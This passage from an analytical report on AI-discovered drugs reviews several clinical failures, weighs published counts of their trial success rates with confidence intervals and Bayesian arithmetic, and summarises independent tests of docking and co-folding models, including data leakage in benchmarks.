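Exscientia had more control over its next drug, EXS-21546. It designed the compound, while the German company Evotec supplied biology and chemistry. Tumours produce adenosine, which switches off nearby immune cells through a receptor called A2A, and EXS-21546 blocks that receptor. The first trial began in December 2020. In April 2021 Exscientia announced the drug as the first AI-designed molecule meant to help the immune system attack cancer, and said the team had found it within eight months. The search had taken only 163 compounds. The target was already familiar, though, and CAS found that Janssen had patented A2A blockers of the same shape in the late 2000s.

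The first trial enrolled 60 healthy men. In June 2022 Exscientia reported that blood levels of the drug matched its predictions and that nobody had the brain side effects its designers had set out to avoid. Only one group of eight took repeated doses, for 14 days. Three days after the last dose, one man in that group had a sharp rise in liver enzymes, a serious adverse event that went away without treatment. Exscientia then obtained approval for a Phase I/II trial in up to 110 patients with kidney or lung cancer that had resisted immunotherapy (Exscientia, 2022). The efficacy endpoint was the share of patients whose tumours responded.

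In October 2023 Exscientia announced that it would wind down the trial before it got that far. The company now believed that a drug of this type must block the receptor strongly and for a long time, and a rival's recent data supported this. Its modelling suggested that EXS-21546 would have difficulty reaching "a suitable therapeutic index", meaning a wide enough gap between the dose that works and the dose that harms. Hopkins gave a different account in Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*, published the same month. He said the trial had not failed, since the company did not have full results, and that stopping was "a strategic decision" in favour of two better cancer drugs.

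Both accounts can be true, because a company that expects its drug to fail has a strategic reason to stop developing it. But the reason Exscientia gave in writing concerns the drug's properties, which would have been a problem even for a company with unlimited money.

### BEN-2293, an eczema treatment that was safe and did nothing

In February 2021 BenevolentAI (2021) announced that the first patient had received BEN-2293, a treatment for atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema. Patients apply it to the skin, where it blocks TrkA, TrkB and TrkC, three receptors involved in itch and inflammation. BenevolentAI had designed the molecule itself and called it "best in class".

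Accounts differ on whether AI also chose the target. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D* credits the company's AI platform with identifying the approach to the disease. After the drug failed, BenevolentAI told Endpoints News that it had not used its target-finding method for this programme, but had used it for a newer drug for ulcerative colitis. The company had an interest in saying so, since the method was its main asset. If its account is correct, we can learn little from the failure about AI's ability to choose targets.

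The trial was a Phase IIa study in which 91 adults used either the drug or a placebo for 28 days. According to Clinical Trials Arena, 49 were on the drug and 42 on placebo. The drug met the primary endpoint of safety and tolerability, but it did no better than placebo on the secondary endpoints, which were improvement in itch and in a score that combines the area and severity of the eczema. BenevolentAI's chief scientific officer, Anne Phelan, called the efficacy results "not conclusive" but thought the eczema scores still supported the hypothesis, according to pharmaphorum's *BenevolentAI lead atopic dermatitis drug misses the mark*.

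Phelan was partly right. If 30% of the patients in each group had improved, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups of 49 and 42 patients would be about 19 percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. A new eczema drug needs a fairly large benefit because good treatments already exist. BenevolentAI abandoned the drug soon afterwards.

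### REC-994, a drug picked by its effect on cells

The American company Recursion grew out of work at the University of Utah on cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can cause seizures and bleeding. In a study published in 2015, Gibson and colleagues switched off one of the genes behind the disease in human cells and treated the cells with about 2,100 known compounds. They then used software to compare photographs of the cells and find which compounds made the sick ones look healthy again. Tempol, an old chemical that neutralises a reactive form of oxygen called superoxide, was one of the best compounds in cells and then in mice. The software therefore contributed a new use for an existing compound, which Recursion developed as REC-994.

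Recursion began its Phase II trial in 2022, with 62 patients taking one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The company's filing, Recursion (2024), describes it as a trial of safety and tolerability, with efficacy as an exploratory question. In September 2024 Recursion announced that the drug had met the primary endpoint, safety. Brain scans suggested that the lesions were shrinking in patients on the higher dose, but neither the patients nor their doctors had noticed an improvement. Recursion stopped the programme in May 2025 because longer follow-up had not confirmed the trend on the scans.

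A trend on scans of about twenty people per group, with no change in how the patients felt, often arises by chance. It was reasonable for Recursion to follow it up and to stop when it faded.

### VRG50635, an AI-chosen target for ALS

Verge Genomics, a Californian company, came closest to testing what Insilico is testing with rentosertib. It used machine learning to analyse gene activity in brain and spinal cord tissue from people who had died of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The analysis pointed to an enzyme called PIKfyve. Verge developed VRG50635, a pill that blocks the enzyme, and announced its first trial, in healthy volunteers, in 2022. A small trial in patients followed in 2024.

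Verge ended that trial in December 2024 after seeing no sign of benefit. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. It would be the clearest failure of an AI-chosen target, but the target did not come purely from AI. Academic researchers had reported in 2018 that blocking PIKfyve helped nerve cells grown from patients with one form of ALS. The failure is also harder to interpret because Verge has released few figures from the trial and nearly every drug tried against ALS has failed.

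### SGR-2921, a cancer drug linked to two deaths

SGR-2921 came from Schrödinger, whose simulations helped find zasocitinib, and people disagree about whether to call either one an AI drug. SGR-2921 blocks CDC7, an enzyme that cells need to copy their DNA. Other companies had already tested CDC7 blockers in people, so the software contributed the molecule but not the target.

Schrödinger began a Phase I trial of SGR-2921 in 2023 to test its safety and find a dose for patients whose acute myeloid leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. The company stopped in August 2025 because it concluded that the drug had contributed to the deaths of two patients. It had seen some activity against the leukaemia, but doctors usually treat this disease with combinations of drugs, and Schrödinger judged that SGR-2921 would be hard to combine safely with others. This is the clearest of the six explanations.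 Three months later, the company announced that it would stop taking its own drugs into clinical trials once its current trials had finished.

### How a failed drug can meet its endpoint

BenevolentAI (2023) began its announcement of the BEN-2293 results with safety, saying the trial had "successfully met" its primary endpoint. It then reported that the drug had missed its efficacy endpoints, followed by a more encouraging finding in some of the patients. The announcement was accurate, but an ointment with no active ingredient would also have met the safety endpoint.

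The company designed the trial to test whether the drug worked. It said the secondary endpoints were "specifically powered", meaning it had enrolled enough patients to detect an effect of the size it hoped for. The trial's official title, in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Clinical Trial Results* (2023), describes it as a proof-of-concept study of safety and efficacy. The drug had been described as "best in class" in 2021, but its results now needed further investigation. Yet in the version of the same release that it filed as an official market notice, BenevolentAI (2023) still promised that its platform offered "a higher probability of clinical success".

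Exscientia's language about EXS-21546 changed in a similar way. In April 2021 the company said the drug had "potential for best-in-class characteristics". In June 2022, after blood levels in a trial in healthy men matched the prediction, a senior executive said the data showed that the AI platform could create molecules "with a high level of translatability to human biology". In October 2023 the company reported the drug's poor prospects in a release about "pipeline prioritisation", under a heading for programmes it might offer to partners. That release credited the AI platform with producing eight drug candidates "at a pace that is substantially faster than current industry standards", but did not mention the platform in connection with EXS-21546.

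Safety is a normal primary endpoint for an early trial, and using it doesn't imply that a company is hiding a failure. Recursion used it for REC-994 and Insilico used it for rentosertib. But headlines rarely state what the endpoint was, so readers who want to know whether a drug worked need to find the efficacy results, wherever the company has reported them.

### Sorting the causes

None of the six drugs clearly failed for business reasons alone. The table gives the most likely cause for each and the information needed to confirm it.

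| Drug | What AI or computation did | Most likely cause | What is missing for a firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Helped design the molecule | The molecule | Which Phase I criterion it missed |
| EXS-21546 | Helped design the molecule | The molecule, then a business choice between drugs | Results in patients, and whether blocking A2A helps at any dose |
| BEN-2293 | Role in design and target choice unclear | The idea about the disease | Whether enough drug reached the receptors in the skin |
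| REC-994 | Found a new use for a known compound | The idea about the disease | Whether it lowered superoxide in the brain's blood vessels |
| VRG50635 | Chose the target, with some earlier academic support | The idea about the disease | Full results, and whether it blocked PIKfyve in the nervous system |
| SGR-2921 | Helped design the molecule, largely by simulation | Toxicity | Whether the harm came from blocking CDC7 itself |

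The last column matters because the categories overlap. Healthy bone marrow also needs CDC7, so blocking the enzyme may itself have harmed the patients taking SGR-2921. If so, a better-designed molecule would have had the same problem, and the fault would lie with the choice of target. But a sound idea can also look wrong if the drug never reached its site of action. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure whether the drug hit its target in the patients who did not improve. Exscientia published similar evidence from healthy volunteers, showing that EXS-21546 blocked the A2A signal in their immune cells. There is little or no public evidence of this kind for the three drugs with the weakest case for their disease theory.

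Lowe concluded from BenevolentAI's troubles in 2023 that no AI system then in existence reduced the risk of a drug failing in trials because of a poor target or toxicity. The Century of Biology's *Machine brains and their discontents*, which quotes him, argues much as Koller does that companies can gather plenty of data for designing molecules, but that clinical data for choosing targets are scarce. The failures of BEN-2293, REC-994 and VRG50635 fit this explanation well. Those of DSP-1181 and EXS-21546 don't, because Exscientia was designing molecules, supposedly the easier problem, for targets that others had studied for years.

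### Do the defenders have a point?

Defenders of AI drug discovery usually point out, correctly, that most drugs fail, whoever designs them. A few failures are therefore weak evidence against it. Endpoints News described the field's record in 2023 as "0-for-3", counting DSP-1181, EXS-21546 and BEN-2293. If each drug had Chancellor's 6.7% chance of approval, all three would fail 81% of the time. If AI had doubled the chance to 13.4%, all three would still fail 65% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.25, so the three failures should barely change anyone's view on whether AI doubles the chance of approval. Adding REC-994, VRG50635 and SGR-2921 would bias the calculation, because they were chosen for having failed.

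The same arithmetic counts against the stronger claims, because if AI drugs succeeded 90% of the time, three failures in a row would happen once in a thousand tries. Patrick Malone, an investor at KdT Ventures, told Endpoints News that someone who took a decade of publicity at face value would expect AI to raise the success rate from 5% to 90%, whereas people who know the models would expect "maybe 6% or 7%". A company can reasonably defend its failures as what one would expect from any drug, but it can't easily also say that its platform makes success more likely, which is the promise that attracted much of the money.

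Defenders also argue that failing early saves money, and stopping before Phase III does avoid the most expensive stage. Exscientia stopped EXS-21546 before most of its planned 110 patients could have enrolled, partly because of a computer model, which looks like a good use of modelling. BenevolentAI sensibly tested efficacy in its drug's first human trial. But at Chancellor's rates, about 87% of all drugs entering trials drop out before Phase III, so AI companies would have to show that theirs fail sooner or more cheaply than usual.

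Some AI-discovered drugs fail late in testing, when failure is usually most expensive. MedCity News reported in 2023 that ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug that Sumitomo had found with a partner's AI platform, failed two Phase III trials, the first of them in 435 adults. Patients on placebo also improved considerably, which may have hidden a real effect.

A stronger financial argument is that if software can produce a candidate in eight months, each failure costs less and a company can afford more attempts. Ivan Griffin, a co-founder of BenevolentAI, told Endpoints News that the gains in speed and cost before human trials "have been done" and that better odds in trials would take longest to prove. But those savings also have to cover the software and the people who build it. By October 2023, Exscientia, BenevolentAI and Recursion had lost a combined total of more than $1.5 billion. That money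 paid for much more than three failed drugs, but the losses show that cheaper candidates had not yet made the companies cheap to run.

The strongest defence is that these drugs came from old methods. The screen behind REC-994 dates from 2015 or earlier, and Exscientia's first two molecules entered trials before AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, became publicly available in July 2021. Exscientia was already calling EXS-21546 "a pilot programme from the early days of our platform" in June 2022, when the news about the drug was still good, so it did not invent this defence afterwards. The failures, like zasocitinib's success, are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

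Yet newer models help only where they address what went wrong. A model that predicts binding more accurately would not have made BEN-2293 work if blocking the Trk receptors does nothing for eczema. Hopkins more or less conceded this when he told Endpoints News that better molecules were not enough to change the odds in trials, and that Exscientia also needed "better translational models", meaning laboratory tests that better predict results in patients. The company had begun to use more human tissue samples, which addresses the right problem by changing the data as much as the AI.

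### What the companies did next

Recursion agreed to buy Exscientia in August 2024 and completed the deal that November. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, treat the merger as part of a wider correction that came after early clinical results fell short of the expectations behind the companies' valuations. The combined company made deep cuts in May 2025. Besides REC-994, it dropped a drug for a rare tumour disorder and another for a bowel infection, and it paused a cancer drug that acts on the enzyme LSD1.

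That last decision bears on Exscientia's explanation for ending EXS-21546, because the LSD1 drug was one of the two it had wanted to concentrate on instead. The other, now called REC-617, blocks the enzyme CDK7. By December 2024 it had produced a partial response, a substantial shrinking of the tumour, in one of 18 patients whom doctors could assess. One response has some significance because these patients had already been through many treatments, but it isn't yet evidence of a better drug.

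Recursion's most promising result so far is for REC-4881, a pill for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps and usually leads to cancer. Takeda made the molecule, and Recursion used its platform to match it to the disease. In December 2025 the company reported that the total size of polyps in 12 patients had fallen by a median of 43% after 12 weeks. The trial has no placebo group, but these polyps rarely shrink on their own, so the result is stronger evidence than it would be in eczema, where patients often improve on placebo. Still, 12 patients are too few to show how large the effect is or whether the drug prevents cancer.

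BenevolentAI laid off about 180 people after the eczema trial and left the stock exchange in 2025, when it merged into a private company. Such endings weaken the evidence, because private companies have to disclose less to investors and teams that have lost their jobs rarely write up negative trials.

One of the early molecules, DSP-0038, is still in development. Exscientia and Sumitomo designed it together for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. It entered Phase I in May 2021, and Sumitomo Pharma's *Profiles of Major Products under Development* (2026) still lists it. It came from the same partnership and software as DSP-1181, and CAS found that most of the compounds in its patent also share their shapes with approved drugs.

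## Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often than other drugs?

In both of the main published counts, AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I more often than other drugs. They did about as well as other drugs in Phase II, but so few have finished that stage that their true success rate could be half the usual one or double it. It's unclear how much of the Phase I advantage comes from AI. Companies that use AI may choose safer targets, for example, or report fewer of their failures.

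### The first count: 21 of 24 in Phase I, 4 of 10 in Phase II

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. The Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy, was behind it. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, by Meier, Markey and van Langen on the consultancy's website, presents the count as a first analysis of what "AI-native" biotech companies have in trials, meaning companies that have built their research around AI from the start.

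*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the count worked. It covered the pipelines of more than 100 such companies and included 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Its broad definition of AI-discovered included small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered, older drugs for which AI had found a new use, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had picked. By December 2023, 21 of the 24 compounds that had completed Phase I had succeeded (87.5%), as had four of the ten that had completed Phase II. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary on the trade site HealthManagement.org, points out that the count left out drugs that large pharmaceutical companies had found with AI.

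The comparison depends on what counts as success. Industry-wide success rates, such as Chancellor's, usually give the share of drugs that moved on to the next phase. A count of drugs that completed a trial with acceptable results would be higher, because companies shelve some drugs that pass. Lopes and colleagues call the 21 drugs successful without defining success. The totals also don't quite match. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, report that 67 of the 75 compounds were still in trials in 2023. That means only eight had dropped out, yet nine had been unsuccessful in one phase or the other. At least one of the nine was apparently still in testing, perhaps for another disease.

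Companies stopped developing several of the Phase II drugs for business or operational reasons, according to the HealthManagement.org summary. If that was true of three of the six failures, leaving those three out would raise the success rate from 40% to 57%. But the usual success rates also count drugs dropped for business reasons as failures, so it would be unfair to exclude them only for AI drugs.

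### IQVIA's count at small companies

In 2026, IQVIA made a fairer comparison, between AI-enabled programmes at small companies and other programmes at companies of the same type and size. In the most recent three-year window, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, which Roland calls a substantial advantage over their peers. Their Phase II success rate was level with their peers', and too few had finished Phase III to compare.

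Roland gives neither the number of programmes nor the peers' success rate, and the IQVIA Institute's public summary mentions only "increased success rates among AI-driven programs". Without the number of programmes, readers can't judge how precise the 75% figure is. If it came from 20 programmes, the true rate could plausibly lie between 51% and 91%, compared with 65% to 83% if it came from 100.

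Roland also offers an argument that the advantage is real. If AI were only getting weak drugs through Phase I, a larger share would fail in Phase II, and IQVIA did not find that. If Chancellor's other rates stayed the same, raising Phase I success from 47.3% to 75% would lift a drug's chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. But it is hard to show with a small cohort that the Phase II rate is unchanged. If 20 AI-enabled programmes had completed Phase II and six had succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so IQVIA could easily have missed a serious drop.

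### Could the results be luck?

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 4 successes in 10, it runs from about 12% to 74%. If the true rate were 12%, the chance of four or more successes would be only 2.5%, and if it were 74%, the chance of four or fewer would be only 2.5%. Jayatunga's result, 21 successes in 24, has an interval of about 68% to 97%, so it is compatible with IQVIA's 75%.

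We can also assume that AI makes no difference and ask how often ordinary drugs would do this well. The answer depends on which drugs we use for comparison. Jayatunga and colleagues used historical ranges of 40–65% for Phase I and roughly 40% for Phase II. The table compares their results with the tops of those ranges and with rates from Chancellor, from Sertkaya and colleagues, and from a database of cancer programmes cited by Singhera and colleagues.

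| Comparison group | Usual Phase I rate | Chance of 21 or more passes in 24 | Usual Phase II rate | Chance of 4 or more passes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer programmes, 2017–25 | 35.3% | under 1 in a million | 20.8% | 14% |
| All programmes, 2014–23 (Chancellor) | 47.3% | 1 in 20,000 | 28.0% | 30% |
| Data to 2018 (Sertkaya and colleagues) | 60.2% | 1 in 270 | 35.9% | 51% |
| Top of the historical range | 65% | 1 in 75 | 40% | 62% |
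| All programmes, 2006–08 (Chancellor) | about 75% | 1 in 9 | – | – |

Chance is unlikely to explain the Phase I result, except when the comparison is with the industry's record from nearly 20 years ago. Chance could easily explain the Phase II result in every row of the table. The calculation assumes that the AI drugs were a representative sample and that everyone measured success the same way, and there are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

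### Other explanations for the Phase I advantage

According to Singhera and colleagues, Bender's group objected that most AI programmes address established biology and chemistry, which lowers the risk of problems with safety or with how the body handles the drug. If an earlier drug has already blocked an enzyme in thousands of people without much harm, a new drug against that enzyme is less likely to cause unexpected problems in Phase I. Chemists working on a familiar target also start with a good idea of which molecular shapes the body tolerates.

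Some AI-discovered drugs against new targets have also passed Phase I. Rentosertib and VRG50635 both went on from healthy volunteers to patients, although no earlier drug had tested their targets in the diseases they were meant to treat. Two examples are too few to give a success rate. A familiar target doesn't guarantee success either, since DSP-1181 failed in Phase I against a receptor that its developers knew well. A more informative test would compare each AI drug with other drugs against the same target, as the trial of zasocitinib against Sotyktu did for a single pair.

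The loose label could also inflate the success rate. The first count included old drugs with new uses, and people were already known to tolerate many of those. Such drugs should nearly always pass, whatever the AI contributed. But for this bias to explain the whole gap, 15 of the 24 drugs would have to be easy passes of this kind. The success rate among the rest would then be about 65%, the top of the historical range.

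Undisclosed failures are a more serious worry. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, point out that disclosure is voluntary and favours success. In *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, Niazi (2026) warns that the results come partly from the companies. A private company can take a drug off its website without announcing that it failed, and a researcher who later checks the company's pipeline may never learn that the drug existed. Eight undisclosed Phase I failures would lower the rate from 87.5% to 66%, and about 20 would lower it to Chancellor's average. Eight is conceivable, because 51 of the 75 compounds had no completed Phase I trial in the count and companies can leave a stalled drug listed as active for years. Twenty seems unlikely. IQVIA checked how each programme had used AI, which reduced the labelling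 problem but could not reveal unreported failures.

The comparison group also matters. About half of the studies of AI drugs were in cancer, according to Lopes and colleagues, and cancer drugs fail more often than most. Taking that into account makes the AI drugs' advantage look even bigger, as the first row of the table shows. But a Phase I cancer trial usually enrols patients and can last for years, while a trial in healthy volunteers may be over in months. Cancer drugs may therefore have made up a smaller share of the 24 drugs that had finished by the end of 2023 than of the full list. That could have raised the AI drugs' success rate, because trials in healthy volunteers are easier to pass.

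Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules, while Chancellor counted pairings of a drug with a disease. A molecule that works in one disease out of four might count as one success by the first method, but as one success and three failures by the second. This makes AI drugs look better than they would if they were counted Chancellor's way.

Some of the difference may reflect how much money the companies had. AI companies raised a great deal around 2021, and a small company with plenty of cash and only one or two drugs has a strong reason to continue after a mediocre Phase I trial, while a large company with 50 drugs can be more selective. IQVIA's comparison accounts for company size but, as far as Roland describes it, not for funding.

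The advantage is probably real but smaller than the gap between 87.5% and 47.3% suggests. IQVIA still found an advantage after vetting its programmes and comparing companies of similar size. The advantage also has a plausible mechanism, since models that predict solubility, absorption and toxicity address what Phase I tests. Stańczak and Niazi are more cautious, and consider the figures consistent with AI improving molecules at an early stage but not enough to establish that it does.

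### What ten Phase II results can tell us

Ten drugs are far too few to show that AI makes no difference in Phase II. Four successes in ten would be unsurprising if AI had raised the success rate from 30% to 60% or cut it to 15%. The result is usually taken to mean that AI makes good molecules but hasn't improved the choice of targets, which is how Stańczak and Niazi interpret the return to historical rates. They may be right, and failures such as BEN-2293 and REC-994 fit that interpretation.

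A worked example shows how little the ten results should move anyone's estimate. Suppose that before seeing them you expect 30% of AI drugs to pass Phase II, and you hold this view about as firmly as if you had already watched 30 such drugs, with 9 successes. Adding the new results gives 13 successes in 40 drugs:

(9 + 4) / (30 + 10) = 13 / 40 = 32.5%

The estimate rises by two and a half percentage points, though the size of the change depends on how firmly you held the original view. A prior worth 10 drugs would move to 35%, and one worth 300 would move only to 30.3%. Four successes in ten are about 1.25 times as probable if the true rate is 40% as they are if it is 30%. This evidence for AI is about as strong as the evidence against it from the "0-for-3" record of 2023.

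How many drugs would it take to settle the matter? Suppose the usual Phase II rate is known to be 30% and the true rate for AI drugs is 40%. Statisticians commonly ask for a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of drugs needed is then

n = [(1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / 0.1]² ≈ 170

The ordinary success rate is uncertain, as the table shows. If researchers had to estimate it from a matched group of other drugs, they would need about 356 drugs in each group. A larger effect, such as AI doubling the rate from 30% to 60%, would probably be detectable after about 20 completed programmes.

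A later count suggests that 170 is a long way off. Haque and Sai-Palm counted AI-enabled drugs across the industry in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. They found 117 that had entered human trials, from 63 companies, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. The figures don't measure how many succeeded. Even if all 117 eventually finished Phase II, there would be too few to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 30% one, and many will never get that far.

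In 2026, Haque and Sai-Palm found fewer completed Phase II trials than Jayatunga and colleagues had found by the end of 2023. The number of drugs that have ever completed Phase II can't fall, so the two teams must have used different rules for what counts as an AI drug or a completed phase. The totals are so small that disagreeing about two or three drugs can change the success rate more than several years of new results. IntuitionLabs also cites a tracker that listed more than 173 AI-designed programmes in early 2026, but does not reconcile that list with the count of 117.

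There is even less evidence about the whole path from first human trial to approval. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a 2026 review, finds little independent evidence that AI makes cancer drugs more likely to complete it.

### How "80 to 90%" lost its sample size

The first count, 21 drugs out of 24, is now much better known as a percentage, partly because the original paper's abstract gives the Phase I rate as 80–90% and mentions the limited sample only in connection with Phase II. The range also looks like a margin of error, but the actual 95% interval is about three times as wide.

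Some later papers give the count, 21 of 24. Lopes and colleagues reported it in January 2025 and warned that the sample was small. *Redefining drug discovery*, an October 2026 review of cancer drugs, also reports it and cautions against taking it as proof that AI can solve drug development. Others give only percentages. *Digital Alchemy*, a 2025 review, compares success rates of 80–90% for AI drugs with 40–65% for traditional ones and concludes that this "significantly improves the probability of success for new drugs". Singhera and colleagues wrote in September 2026 of success rates "approaching 90%", but added that the meaning of the Phase I improvement is contested. Stańczak and Niazi discuss the biases at length but also leave out the sample size of 24.

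News articles also credited the figure to other sources. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence designed drugs Hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials* rounds it up in the headline and says biotech firms "are reporting" it. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* credits the same 80–90% and 40% to an "early analysis" by PitchBook, a firm that sells data to investors. The article warns about sample size, but it says that AI-focused companies had completed "just 10 clinical trials so far". In the first count, 10 was the number of drugs that had finished Phase II, and another 24 had finished Phase I.

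PitchBook also used a different benchmark for Phase II, comparing AI drugs' 40% success rate with an industry average of 29%, and found that AI drugs were ahead. Jayatunga and colleagues had compared the same rate with a historical average of about 40% and found no difference. Niazi concluded in a 2025 review that AI compounds were progressing through trials at much the same rate as other drugs. The three sources therefore disagree on whether AI drugs do better in both phases, in one or in neither.

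BioSpace reports a projection by PitchBook that, if the early results last, a drug's overall chance of success may rise from about 8% to 18%. Multiplying the first count's two success rates by Chancellor's rates for Phase III and FDA review gives nearly the same answer:

87.5% × 40% × 55.0% × 91.8% ≈ 17.7%

Almost half of the improvement over Chancellor's 6.7% comes from the Phase II success rate of 4 in 10. Replacing that rate with his ordinary Phase II rate of 28% lowers the estimated chance of approval to 12.4%. The 95% interval for 4 in 10 is wide enough that the chance of approval could be anywhere from about 5%, which is worse than average, to 33%.

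## Do AI methods for drug discovery perform as claimed when others test them?

Independent tests support some of developers' claims about AI drug-discovery software. Models that predict how a molecule sits in a protein do better than older software on familiar proteins but usually fail on cases unlike their training data. In the best-known independent test of models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, the models were less accurate than simple arithmetic. Predictions of binding strength help to rank molecules but have large errors. The best figures for antibody design come from the companies that built the software. In blind contests, fewer than 4% of the molecules that expert teams picked by computer bound to their target.

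### The molecules designed in 21 days

In September 2019 Insilico Medicine, which later developed rentosertib, reported that a generative model had designed potent blockers of DDR1, an enzyme that plays a part in scarring, in 21 days. The researchers trained the model on known DDR1 blockers, drug patents and a large library of molecules. It produced 30,000 structures, which they narrowed to 40. Chemists made six that looked easy to synthesise, and the project took 46 days, including laboratory tests. Four of the six blocked the enzyme. The best, compound 1, was potent enough to halve the enzyme's activity at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, and it did reasonably well in mice.

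Walters and Murcko (2020), in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry*, objected that compound 1 closely resembled a known drug. Walters published the comparison as a short program, *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics*. It searches about 3,100 drugs for the closest match to compound 1 and finds ponatinib, a leukaemia drug already on the market. Ponatinib also blocks DDR1, at 9 nanomolar, and chemists had described many of its relatives in 2013, so compound 1's strength against DDR1 was not very surprising. Walters worked for Relay Therapeutics, a competitor of Insilico, and Murcko sat on Relay's board, but anyone can rerun the program.

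Insilico had checked novelty differently and found that 39 of the 40 structures probably fell outside existing patents. But a small change to a molecule can be enough to avoid a patent, so a compound can be legally new and still closely resemble a known drug. The claim of speed holds up, but the experiment did not show that the model could find something chemists would have missed.

A fair test of novelty would compare each generated molecule with its closest relative in the training data. It would also give a competitor, such as a chemist or a simple program that swaps pieces of known blockers, the same six attempts at the same enzyme. If the competitor's molecules bind as well and are just as unusual, the AI has added little.

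Researchers can also test a model by hiding the later part of a real project from it. One group trained a widely used generative model on early compounds from 11 projects, then checked whether it proposed compounds that chemists had made later. In five public projects, 1.6% of the model's 100 top-scoring molecules matched a later compound. In six private company projects, none did. This test is strict, because a model could propose good molecules that the chemists never tried.

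### How data leakage raises a score

Data leakage causes the same problem in benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 test cases, and 80 of them closely resemble something in the training data. Model A has largely memorised its training data, while model B has learned more general rules.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 familiar cases | 72 right (90%) | 64 right (80%) |
| 20 unfamiliar cases | 6 right (30%) | 10 right (50%) |
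| Benchmark score | 78% | 74% |

Leakage of test data into training can inflate every model's benchmark score and also put the wrong model first. The top-scoring model may then be a worse choice than a lower-ranked one for a company working on an unfamiliar protein.

Developers usually try to prevent leakage by training on structures published before a certain date and testing on later ones. Walters says in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that this isn't enough, because researchers often publish structures nearly identical to earlier ones. He found eight such cases in PoseBusters, a popular benchmark of how molecules sit in proteins.

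Sometimes the test cases themselves may be in the training data. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold 2, on 60 PoseBusters cases and notes that the model's training data may include 21 of them. DeepMind avoided this problem in its own published test by using a version trained only on older structures. Some developers now screen their test cases carefully. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 cases from another benchmark because scientists had submitted those structures to the public databank before the cutoff date, even though the databank released them afterwards.

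### Predicting how a drug sits in a protein

Traditional docking software fits a molecule into a protein structure that the user supplies. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the molecule's atoms are on average within 2 ångströms (slightly more than the length of a typical carbon–carbon bond) of their true positions. Most papers on co-folding report success rates of 80–90%, according to Walters.

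In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a harder benchmark called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 high-quality structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. They scored each case from 0 to 100 by how closely its binding pocket and the position of its molecule matched anything in the training data. They also required predictions to get the contacts between molecule and protein right.

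All four models did worse as the cases became less familiar. Walters describes the decline as almost linear, from the usual 80–90% to around half in the middle of the scale. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports results for 90 molecules scoring below 20, the least familiar cases. AlphaFold 3's top-ranked prediction was right for 29% of them, compared with 28% for the newer ESMFold2, 21% for Protenix and 16% for OpenDDE. With so few molecules, AlphaFold 3's true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, so its lead over ESMFold2 is not meaningful. An average over the whole benchmark would hide the decline because unfamiliar cases are rare. In the version described on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, 76 of 2,073 cases are in the lowest band and 477 are in the highest.

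The models usually found the right pocket, so most errors came from placing the molecule wrongly inside it. Škrinjar and colleagues also tested Boltz-2, whose training data included more than 25,000 additional structures. Those structures made more of the test cases familiar but did not seem to improve accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. Walters reports in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that two later models, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, had the same weakness.

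Two smaller experiments suggest why. Masters and colleagues altered proteins on the computer so that their pockets could no longer hold the molecule properly, for instance by filling them with bulky amino acids. AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecule there, within about 2.3 ångströms of its original position. Nittinger and colleagues took 16 proteins that can bind molecules at two sites. The models often put a molecule in the main site when it belonged in the other one, although the correct structures were probably in their training data. Walters, who describes both studies, notes that Masters tested only three proteins. The results suggest that the models rely more on where molecules usually sit than on the forces that hold them there.

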